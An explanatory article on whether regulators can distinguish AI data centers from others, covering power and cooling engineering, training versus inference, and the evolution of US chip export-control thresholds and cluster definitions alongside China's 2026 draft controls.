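# Can regulators tell an AI data center from any other data center?

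## What is inside a data center, and what AI changes

A data center is a building, or part of one, that holds computers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Banks, hospitals and governments have run data centers for decades, and most of what people do online passes through one. In the past few years, technology companies have begun building data centers mainly for artificial intelligence, and the largest of these draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Governments have responded with rules meant only for AI data centers. Some rules speed up permits, change taxes or waive grid procedures; others ban construction or restrict the export of chips.

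An official who applies such a rule often has little more than one document to go on. A planning officer has a permit application that lists floor area, requested power and cooling equipment. A utility engineer has a meter reading, and an export-control officer has a shipping form with part numbers and the buyer's name. Each has to say whether the facility is for AI, and the document rarely settles it. Electricity meters, for instance, record total use at coarse intervals. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that utilities do not see which devices draw the power or why. For a century they had no need to, because the demands of millions of unrelated customers average out into a smooth total. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that outsiders often do not know who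 uses the computers in a large AI site even after it has opened.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Power reaches a large site at high voltage. A substation steps it down to medium voltage, cables carry it across the site, and transformers near the computer halls lower it again. If the supply fails, batteries in a unit called an uninterruptible power supply keep the computers running until backup generators start. Distribution units divide the power among rows of racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall that each take up about half a square meter of floor. Power supplies inside each rack convert alternating current to direct current, and small regulators beside each processor lower the voltage to about the one volt that a modern chip needs. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) trace this route in *From Grid to Chip* and stress that the converters, batteries and cooling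 systems along it shape how the computers' demand appears to the grid. Two sites with identical chips can therefore look different from outside.

The rack holds servers, each a computer with its own processors and memory, and switches that connect the servers to one another and to the outside world. An ordinary data center does nearly all its computing on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that can run any program. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that one large manufacturer's data center CPUs were rated at 150 to 350 watts in early 2025. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat. To remove it, fans usually push chilled air through the racks, and air conditioners or a loop of chilled water then carry the heat out of the building.

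Two measures of power matter for almost every rule about data centers. IT power feeds the computing equipment, and facility power adds cooling, conversion losses and everything else on the site. Engineers call the ratio between them power usage effectiveness:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

The average ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computers use was 1.52 in 2026, according to the *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) from the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt (MW) grid connection supports about 66 MW of computers. At 1.3, which new buildings in suitable climates routinely reach, it supports 77 MW. A legal limit of 100 MW therefore also needs to specify where power is measured. AI chips account for less than half of an AI data center's power consumption, according to *What you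 need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

### What is different about an AI facility

There is no common definition of an AI data center. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* reserves the term for a facility designed specifically to train AI and to run large AI models and applications. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which had to identify AI data centers from public records, also counts mixed-use facilities with evidence of some AI deployment. There is less disagreement about the engineering changes, each of which leads to the next.

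AI data centers use accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. This suits AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). According to the Congressional Research Service, an advanced data center GPU in early 2025 had a maximum rating of 350 to 700 watts, about twice that of a CPU. A GPU that trains a model may also stay near its maximum for long periods. In one eight-hour run on eight GPUs, average utilization was 93%.

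The largest models are too big for one accelerator, so many accelerators have to work together and exchange data. The links between them (the interconnect) matter nearly as much as the chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, each rack holds 72 GPUs, and each GPU exchanges data with the others in its rack at 1.8 terabytes per second. Links between racks run at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, more than ten times slower. Vera Rubin, the 2026 system from the leading AI chip maker, NVIDIA, doubles the speed within the rack to 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU. Longer cables add delay and degrade the signal, so designers keep them short. Fairwater puts its racks on two floors so that links can run vertically as well as along the row.

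Short cables require crowded racks, which raises rack power density, the electrical power supplied to one rack. Surveys disagree about how dense an ordinary rack is. Donnellan and colleagues find that 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW) is still the most common range for a site's typical rack, at 28% of sites. The average across sites is 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without the few whose typical racks exceed 30 kW. The Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), drawn from the same survey, puts 69% of sites below 10 kW and only 3% at 50 kW or more. A separate survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, found a much higher average of 27 kW for 2026, up from 16 kW the year before, according to a vendor's article, Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* The gap may come partly from who answered and partly from a few very dense sites raising the average. An inspector can learn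 more about what most buildings contain from the Uptime breakdown, because it shows the whole distribution.

Leading AI racks are built for far more power than the average rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row at the Fairwater site near Atlanta. NVIDIA uses a planning figure of 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack at the highest power setting. That is 29 times the 7.8 kW average, and a little over 3 kW for each of the 72 GPUs, including a share of the power for the CPUs, switches and other parts in the rack. Designers of power and cooling systems use the 227 kW figure as a ceiling, and the actual draw varies with the work.

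Air cannot carry off that much heat. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the limit of air cooling alone at roughly 20 to 30 kW per rack, beyond which the necessary airflow becomes impractical. Denser racks use direct liquid cooling. Coolant usually flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and carries the heat out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit, which passes it to a separate water loop. Chillers, cooling towers or large outdoor radiators then release it. The switch to liquid came in stages. NVIDIA (2025) describes a group of eight GB200 racks that needs 1.2 MW, in which liquid cools the processors and air still cools the remaining parts. Vera Rubin racks can be cooled by liquid alone.

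An AI site also holds plenty of equipment besides GPUs, which complicates any test based on the whole building. NVIDIA's standard Vera Rubin group has 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs. The GPUs are packed 72 to a rack and fill only 16 racks; the other 24 hold a second kind of accelerator, CPUs, storage and network switches. The CPU racks are also dense and liquid-cooled, so liquid cooling doesn't prove that a rack holds accelerators. Beside its Wisconsin cluster, Microsoft built a separate facility for storage and ordinary computing, with storage systems as long as five football fields. Backup power also varies between AI sites. The Atlanta site relies on a dependable grid and has no batteries or on-site generators for its GPUs, whereas Epoch AI cites plans for 238 emergency diesel generators at one data center for the AI developer Anthropic.

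Combining many such signs helps up to a point. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* uses a statistical model trained on what companies disclose about their facilities. Few operators publish the relevant details, and an unlabeled site may still be an AI site, so the model had to treat unlabeled sites as unknown. It ranks sites by how likely they are to show evidence of AI. The study describes the model as a screen, and expressly not as a yes-or-no classifier.

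### Training and inference

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. To train a language model, the computer reads text in small units called tokens and predicts each next token. It then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next prediction slightly better. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. A single chip would take far too long to do this, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

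Training needs tight links because of how the work is divided. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters training on a machine of 8,000 racks. Each rack holds a full copy of the model and uses a different slice of the data to calculate how the parameters should change. The racks then pool and average these proposed changes, and every rack receives the average, so the copies stay identical. This cycle repeats at every training step, so one slow link leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. The synchronization sets strict demands on both the capacity and the delay of the network, according to *SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper on a Japanese AI supercomputer.

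Accelerators working in lockstep also produce an unusual electrical load. Bashir and colleagues write that demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts within a second when thousands of accelerators start, pause or resume together.

Inference can be spread out far more. Users' requests are independent of each other, so an operator can place copies of a model in many buildings and send each request to whichever has room. The buildings don't need to be near the users either, because a signal's travel time is short compared with the time needed to generate a long answer. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds from Texas to New York, while a long answer takes around ten seconds to generate.

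Some inference does need fast links, but only over short distances. When a model is too large for one accelerator, the operator divides each calculation among several, which must exchange partial results at every layer before the model can produce the next token. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) describes this traffic as frequent and time-critical. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) says inference can spread over many GPUs and servers without communication bottlenecks, whereas large training jobs span whole clusters and even several buildings. The two accounts are consistent if the fast links are needed only among the chips that serve one copy of the model, often in a single rack. Very fast links inside a rack are then little help in telling whether a facility trains models or only runs them, and high capacity between racks is better evidence of training.

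A data center's equipment is evidence of what the site can do, but the owner can change how it is used from one day to the next. Microsoft designed Fairwater to switch between kinds of AI work, and notes that training is now a mix of jobs. One of these is generating synthetic data, which uses inference from finished models to produce training material for new ones. The company has also built a dedicated optical network between distant sites so that a job too large for one building can run across several.

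### The general legal definition

US federal law has defined a data center since the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. Under *Energy efficiency for data center buildings* (42 U.S.C. 17112), a data center is any facility that primarily contains "electronic equipment used to process, store, and transmit digital ...". It may be a free-standing structure or part of a larger one. The definition also refers to the use of environmental control equipment "to maintain the proper conditions for the operation of electronic equipment". It has no criteria for AI use, chip type or minimum size. A hospital's server room fits the definition as well as Fairwater does, and a cryptocurrency mine arguably fits too, since it also processes digital information.

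The definition's breadth did little harm in 2007, because Congress wanted a voluntary program to spread information about saving energy, and a building included by mistake lost nothing. The U.S. Code also lets the program set separate benchmarks by size and function. Misclassifying a building does more harm when a permit, a tax bill or an export license depends on the definition.

### Three purposes and their errors

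Regulators may need a definition of an AI data center to control who obtains computing power, to manage strain on the grid and on neighbors, or to decide which projects get faster permits or subsidies. A false positive is a facility that meets the definition but has no reason to be covered for that purpose, and a false negative is one that should be covered but doesn't meet the definition. Because these errors depend on the purpose, the same building can be classified correctly under one rule and wrongly under another.

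When a rule aims to control computing power, as export controls on chips do, a false positive is a harmless buyer whom the rule blocks or delays, such as a weather service ordering a supercomputer. Regulators may not be able to spot the mistake from the hardware alone, because NVIDIA offers its GB200 design for both AI and scientific computing. A false negative is a buyer the government wants to restrict who still gathers enough accelerators to train or run an advanced model, possibly by spreading them across several linked sites that each stay below a threshold. This error is hard to undo, because the model still exists even if the authorities later close the cluster.

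For the grid and the neighbors, the AI label is only a proxy for the burden a facility imposes. Bashir and colleagues describe inference sites as smooth loads that rise and fall with the users' day, much like traditional data centers, although they can be several times larger. NVIDIA disagrees and attributes large swings to both training and inference. If a rule against unstable loads relied on the AI label, a modest inference site that strains nothing would be a false positive. A cryptocurrency mine or huge cloud campus that causes the problem but does no AI work would be a false negative. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide rose near a Memphis data center owned by the AI company xAI after gas turbines were installed, and those turbines would have polluted the air whatever the computers were doing.

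Faster permits and subsidies give operators a reason to seek the AI label rather than avoid it. The benefit can be large, since Song and colleagues put typical construction time at 18 to 36 months, against 5 to 10 years for work on the power grid. A false positive is an ordinary project that gets the benefit, perhaps because it has a few accelerator racks, and takes a place in the queue or money that the government intended for AI. A false negative is a real AI project that waits in the ordinary queue or moves to another country. A density test alone would invite such false positives. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 figures, 70% of operators plan to build or upgrade space for high-density equipment within a year. When asked what drives their densest racks, 59% named business software such as databases, and 21% named generative AI training.

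## Defining AI infrastructure by its chips and how they are connected

The engineering changes in an AI facility all start with the accelerator, so one way to define such a facility is to count its chips and ignore the building. US export-control officials have taken this approach since 2022. Many compute-governance researchers, who study how states could steer AI through the hardware it runs on, also favor it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argue that computing hardware differs from data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, in four ways. Large clusters are detectable because they need buildings and power. Suppliers can exclude a buyer because a chip is a physical object and can't be copied like a file. Officials can quantify the hardware, and very few companies control its supply.

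A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips and the equipment used to make them. NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators that leading developers buy, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures those chips and most of their serious rivals. Three firms make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wants to know where AI computing is going can start with these companies' sales records. Tracking electricity or floor space this way would not work, because thousands of suppliers sell them to all kinds of customers.

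Accelerators are also hard to replace for training leading models. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent one takes 10²⁶ calculations. NVIDIA's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer got 40% of that speed in practice, training would take 8,000 H100s a year. With the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, it would take about 54,000. That is possible, but the extra chips need racks, power and networking, and it is hard to buy 54,000 accelerators without leaving records.

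Defining AI infrastructure by its chips is also practical for officials, because the manufacturer does most of the classifying once, when the product comes out, and the officer handling the shipping form looks up a part number. AMD (2026), for example, publishes export scores for its EPYC server processors. Those are ordinary CPUs, and their scores use a separate measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. An exporter shipping CPUs and accelerators together therefore does two calculations under different parts of the regulations.

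### The 2022 test: speed and links together

The United States put the idea into law in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added an entry numbered 3A090 to its control list. A chip fell under the entry if it met two conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
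- It could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.

Anyone who wanted to send such a chip to China needed a license, and the bureau would start from a presumption of denial.

The thresholds almost exactly matched the specifications of NVIDIA's A100, then the most common chip for training large models. The A100 had a score of 4,992 on the first measure and 600 GB/s on the second. The interconnect condition made engineering sense because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. It also kept gaming hardware out of the rule. The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that NVIDIA launched the same month, was fast enough to meet the first condition, but it has no dedicated link to other cards and communicates through the computer's expansion slot at about a tenth of the interconnect threshold.

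But a chip was covered only if it met both conditions, so NVIDIA could avoid coverage by changing just one specification. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. It followed with the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Both chips performed the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses as fast as the originals.

Slower links did leave less of each chip free for computation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, or about 15%, to manage communication. This made training less efficient but did not prevent it. The 2022 test used the right two properties to identify an AI cluster, but it mistakenly exempted chips with a low value on one property, however high their value on the other.

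### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition and rebuilt the entry around a single score, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count one step as two operations, so in practice 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest result in the formula counts. Many data sheets also list a doubled speed for calculations that skip zeros, which exporters must leave out.

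Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by choosing a different precision. An H100 does 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure looks twice as good, but the score is the same:

989.5 × 16 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

*BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data center contractor Introl, gives the newer H200 a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, so TPP doesn't depend on a chip's memory.

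A limit on TPP alone would invite buyers to use many small chips instead of a few large ones. The bureau's answer was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Only area with modern three-dimensional transistors counts. A small chip with a high density is an efficient piece of a large one, and a buyer who collects enough of them has the same computing power. For chips sold for data centers, the 2023 entry set an upper tier and a lower one:

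- The upper tier takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters of lower-tier chips to China could notify the bureau in advance and wait for an answer instead of applying for a full license. The table shows scores for five NVIDIA products, calculated from their rated speeds on 16-bit numbers.

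| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier, on TPP |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both tiers |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Upper tier, on density |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Upper tier, on TPP, although sold for gaming |
| RTX 4090 D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside, because sold for gaming and under 4,800 |

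The L4 shows why density matters. It is a 72-watt card for video processing and light AI jobs, and nobody would choose it to train a leading model. But about eight L4s have the combined computing power of one H100, and a buyer can order thousands.

The H20 shows how a manufacturer can design a chip around a published formula. To make it, NVIDIA disabled most of the computing ability of the H100's silicon, which brought the TPP to 32 points below the lowest threshold that applied and the density to 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Because the bureau had stopped counting interconnect, the H20 kept the H100's full 900 GB/s link, more than twice as fast as that of the H800 it replaced.

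### Chips sold for gaming

A graphics card for games and an AI accelerator do the same kind of arithmetic, so a test based only on performance would also cover equipment that millions of households own. The 2023 entry therefore excluded chips not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", unless their TPP reached 4,800. Below that figure, classification depends on how the company sells the chip. Gaming cards at or above it are classified by performance, although their exporters could again use the notification route.

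US regulators had defined computers by how they are marketed before. ENERGY STAR, the government's energy-efficiency label, drafted a definition of high-performance computing systems whose first criterion is that the machine be "marketed and sold" for that purpose. This test is easy to apply because catalogs and brochures are public. NVIDIA's position on gaming cards is also public. Since 2017, its license for GeForce driver software has forbidden use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. However, marketing is evidence of what the seller intends and gives little information about the buyer.

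Buyers use gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 for AI. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least six RTX 4090s or two H100s. The six cards have to exchange partial results over slow connections, so they are a poor choice for training large models. They work well for running or fine-tuning small models, and they are much cheaper. Soon after the 2023 rule, technology outlets reported that workshops in China were stripping the processors from RTX 4090s and remounting them on slimmer boards that fit side by side in a server.

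NVIDIA released the RTX 4090 D for China with about a tenth of the processing cores disabled and a TPP of 4,707. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750. Someone playing games would hardly notice the cut, and someone running a chatbot at home probably wouldn't either. The distinction protects ordinary consumer trade, which is a reasonable aim, but it does not mean the hardware is unsuited to AI.

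### The H20 and memory bandwidth

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but the speed at which a language model answers a request is often limited by how fast the chip can read memory. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user it spends more time waiting for them than calculating with them. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but reads memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s.

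For example, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each must read 70 gigabytes to generate each token. For one user, memory bandwidth alone therefore limits an H100 to about 48 tokens per second and an H20 to about 57. For this kind of inference, the H20, which fell outside both tiers, could outperform the H100, which the bureau had banned outright. When operators serve many users at once, each reading produces more tokens, and the H100's faster computing gives it the advantage again. Inference has also become more important to developers because newer models reason at length before they answer.

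The bureau extended its controls to memory in two steps. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit next to an accelerator's processor, to the control list as a separate item. This did not cover the H20, whose memory was already packaged with a processor. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a license to send China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel told its Chinese customers the thresholds were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, or 1,700 GB/s for the sum. NVIDIA then released a second version of the RTX 5090 D with a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

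Eighteen months after the bureau removed interconnect from the test, the government restored it as one of several separate triggers. This was a better design than the 2022 test because a chip now had to fall below every limit to avoid the controls. But the government sent the new limits in letters to individual companies, so a company without a letter had no published limits to follow. Within months the administration changed course and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

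### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on January 15. Exporters still need a license for these chips, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

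To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. By Introl's figures, the H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,800. NVIDIA's B200, from the following generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. The H100 also qualifies, as do less powerful chips, provided they were on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

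The rule now defines memory bandwidth to include every connection between the processor and its working memory, wherever the memory chips sit, except traffic that already counts as interconnect. So a manufacturer can't lower the figure by moving memory off the package. The rule also defines interconnect bandwidth and requires the applicant to report it, but sets no ceiling on it. A chip like the H800, with full computing speed and slow links, would gain nothing from its slow links under this test.

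The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of the chips before each shipment and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial stake in the sale. Earlier versions of the control relied on the manufacturer's declared figures.

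The rule also uses TPP to measure quantity. For each product, the total TPP an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. An exporter that has shipped a million H200s to American customers can therefore ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. These conditions concern supply more than the chip's technical characteristics. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

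License review depends on a chip's route as well as on the chip itself. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the easier review covers only exports from the United States. Requests to send the same H200 to China from a third country, or to transfer it from one Chinese company to another, still face a presumption of denial.

### The position in December 2026

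The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the system again on November 19, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Three of its changes are relevant to chip definitions.

The first extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

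The second concerns chips that have not been made yet. A factory can't test such a chip to find its TPP, and the customer who designed it has a reason to understate the figure. An earlier rule therefore requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 unless there are specific grounds to think otherwise. According to 刘 (2026), in *计算机行业事件点评*, a Chinese broker's research note, the presumption applies to chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or later and to those with three-dimensional transistors. One way to overcome it was to show a low enough transistor count, but the note says chip designers from restricted countries can no longer do that and must get onto a US list of approved designers. For these designers, government approval of the firm has replaced a measurement of the chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU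 Remote Access* (2026) likewise reports that factories and packaging firms have fewer options when their customers lack approval.

The third change adds a control on data centers abroad that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. This shifts the focus from single chips to clusters.

An advantage of numerical definitions is that they still work when terminology changes. A footnote in the November rule explains that, because of a recent executive order, the text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". The new term did not change which chips are controlled, because the entry relies on TPP and density and does not depend on the meaning of AI.

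### From chips to clusters

Nobody would call a single H100 chip in a university office AI infrastructure, so a regulator who defines a facility by its chips has to specify how many it must have and what kind of connection makes them one machine. Governments have tried at least five such definitions.

The 2022 rule also defined a "supercomputer" as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to a note in the regulations, this is the volume of 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet (104 cubic feet). Anyone who knows that certain chips or computers are going into a supercomputer in China needs a license, even if the chip controls don't otherwise cover those items.

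The volume limit is a proxy for interconnect. Computers that sit close together are probably working together, and the limit stops an official from adding up unrelated servers across a large campus until they pass 100 petaflops. The proxy is now loose, because 400 racks with 72 GPUs each would hold 28,800 GPUs, while about 1,500 H100s are enough to reach the 100-petaflop threshold.

The bureau wrote the definition mostly for scientific computing, and it uses that field's precisions. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training rarely uses it. The H20 can do almost no 64-bit arithmetic, but it performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so roughly 4,550 H20s in one hall meet the definition of a supercomputer. In 2024 an exporter could send H20s to China freely unless it knew they were going to such a hall.

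President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to defining an AI data center directly. It required companies to tell the government about any large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own terms, the order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second. The cluster also needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

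"Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster, so an owner could not escape the definition by arguing that most pairs of machines have no direct cable. The order did not specify a bit length, so reaching 10²⁰ takes about 101,000 H100s if they use 16-bit numbers but about 50,500 if they use 8-bit numbers. The same administration had solved this problem with TPP in a rule two weeks earlier.

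The words "for training AI" modify a theoretical maximum, so they more plausibly describe what the cluster could do than how it is used. On that reading, a cluster on this scale would be reportable even if its owner only ran finished models on it. A company could also link two buildings, each below the threshold, and train across them.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. It kept the 10²⁰ threshold, specified that speed gained by skipping zeros does not count, and raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Network equipment comes in standard speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 gigabits, so in practice the threshold was 400. That would have left out many ordinary cloud data centers that had moved up to 200 since the order. The proposed definition did not repeat the order's phrase about a single data center. The department had not adopted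 the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

**A national or company allowance.** In January 2025 the outgoing administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was meant to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of "large clusters" of advanced chips. Under its quotas, most countries could receive a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and a single buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the national quota. A rule like this doesn't need to define a cluster, because any large one would require more chips than the quota permits. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

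The November 2026 rule sets the threshold for a "significant volume" of computing power supplied to a customer at 12 million TPP, according to the broker's note and EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That equals 758 H100s or H200s. The broker's note adds that interconnected data centers count together, which closes the gap left by the single-building wording of 2023.

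This threshold is much lower than the one in the executive order, and crossing it has heavier consequences, because the operator needs a license, while the order required only a report. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would do about 10²⁵ calculations in a year, a tenth of what Ostrovsky estimates for a recent leading model, so the threshold looks cautiously low for training alone. But the bureau says it wants to cover computing power that can train *or run* advanced models, and 758 H100s can certainly run one for a great many users.

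China's draft export controls instead use the number of accelerator cards. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a license. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that computing clusters are among them. The entry for clusters, coded 266507X, covers the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which went through the draft's annex item by item.

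The "technology" in the draft is knowledge, not hardware. According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the cluster entry covers high-speed interconnects, methods for keeping a training run going when parts fail, the scheduling of communication, and ways to combine different kinds of chip in one cluster. A Chinese company would need a license to sell a complete plan for a 10,000-card center to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of its cluster-management software. The same company could still sell the chips themselves, because finished products are outside the controls, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

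Ownership also matters. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that a Chinese firm building and running its own computing center abroad would get a license more or less automatically. The cluster could be physically identical whoever owns it, but the ministry is concerned with whether the know-how stays under Chinese control. Comments on the draft closed on November 15, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day it appeared.

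Counting cards is the simplest and crudest of the five measures. It treats ten thousand L4s the same as ten thousand H100s, although the H100s have eight times the TPP. This may not matter for the draft's purposes, since the listed techniques solve problems, such as failures in the middle of a run, that grow with the number of cards whatever their speed. More and more projects will also reach the draft's card count. *十万卡集群将越来越多！工信部：加大力度适配国产算力芯片* (快科技, 2026) reports that a five-year plan from China's industry ministry calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards.

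| Definition | What officials add up | Threshold | About how many H100s | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "supercomputer" (2022) | 64-bit or 32-bit speed within a set volume | 100 or 200 petaflops | 1,500 | The low-precision speed that AI mostly uses |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Peak speed of networked machines in one data center | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 to 101,000 | Bit length; clusters across several sites |
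| Commerce proposal (2024, not adopted) | Peak speed of machines on faster networks | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 to 101,000 | Bit length |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | TPP supplied to companies from listed countries | 12 million TPP | 758 | Memory and interconnect speed |
| China's draft (2026) | Accelerator cards | More than 10,000 cards | 10,000 | The speed of each card |

The largest figure in the H100 column is more than 130 times the smallest, a gap far too wide for a disagreement about engineering to explain. The definitions serve different purposes, and "large" means something different for a report to the government than for a license to serve a Chinese customer. As chips get faster, it also takes fewer of them to reach any threshold in the table except China's.

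### The same chips, different work

None of these definitions depends on what the chips are used for, so a weather service's H100s count the same as a model developer's. Supporters of these definitions generally accept this. They argue that regulators should control computing capacity because the owner can change what the chips run at any time. This argument is strong for export controls, because the exporting government has little say over what runs on the chips once they are abroad.

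Even so, the export rules now rely on statements about use where the numbers alone would give a bad result. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see next. These systems run on the same accelerators, and large ones would easily exceed 12 million TPP. The January 2026 rule requires an applicant to certify that the chips are not for military use, and to list the remote customers in China and seven other places who will rent time on them. A laboratory can confirm a chip's TPP to within a few percent, but the bureau depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter to check the certificate about use.

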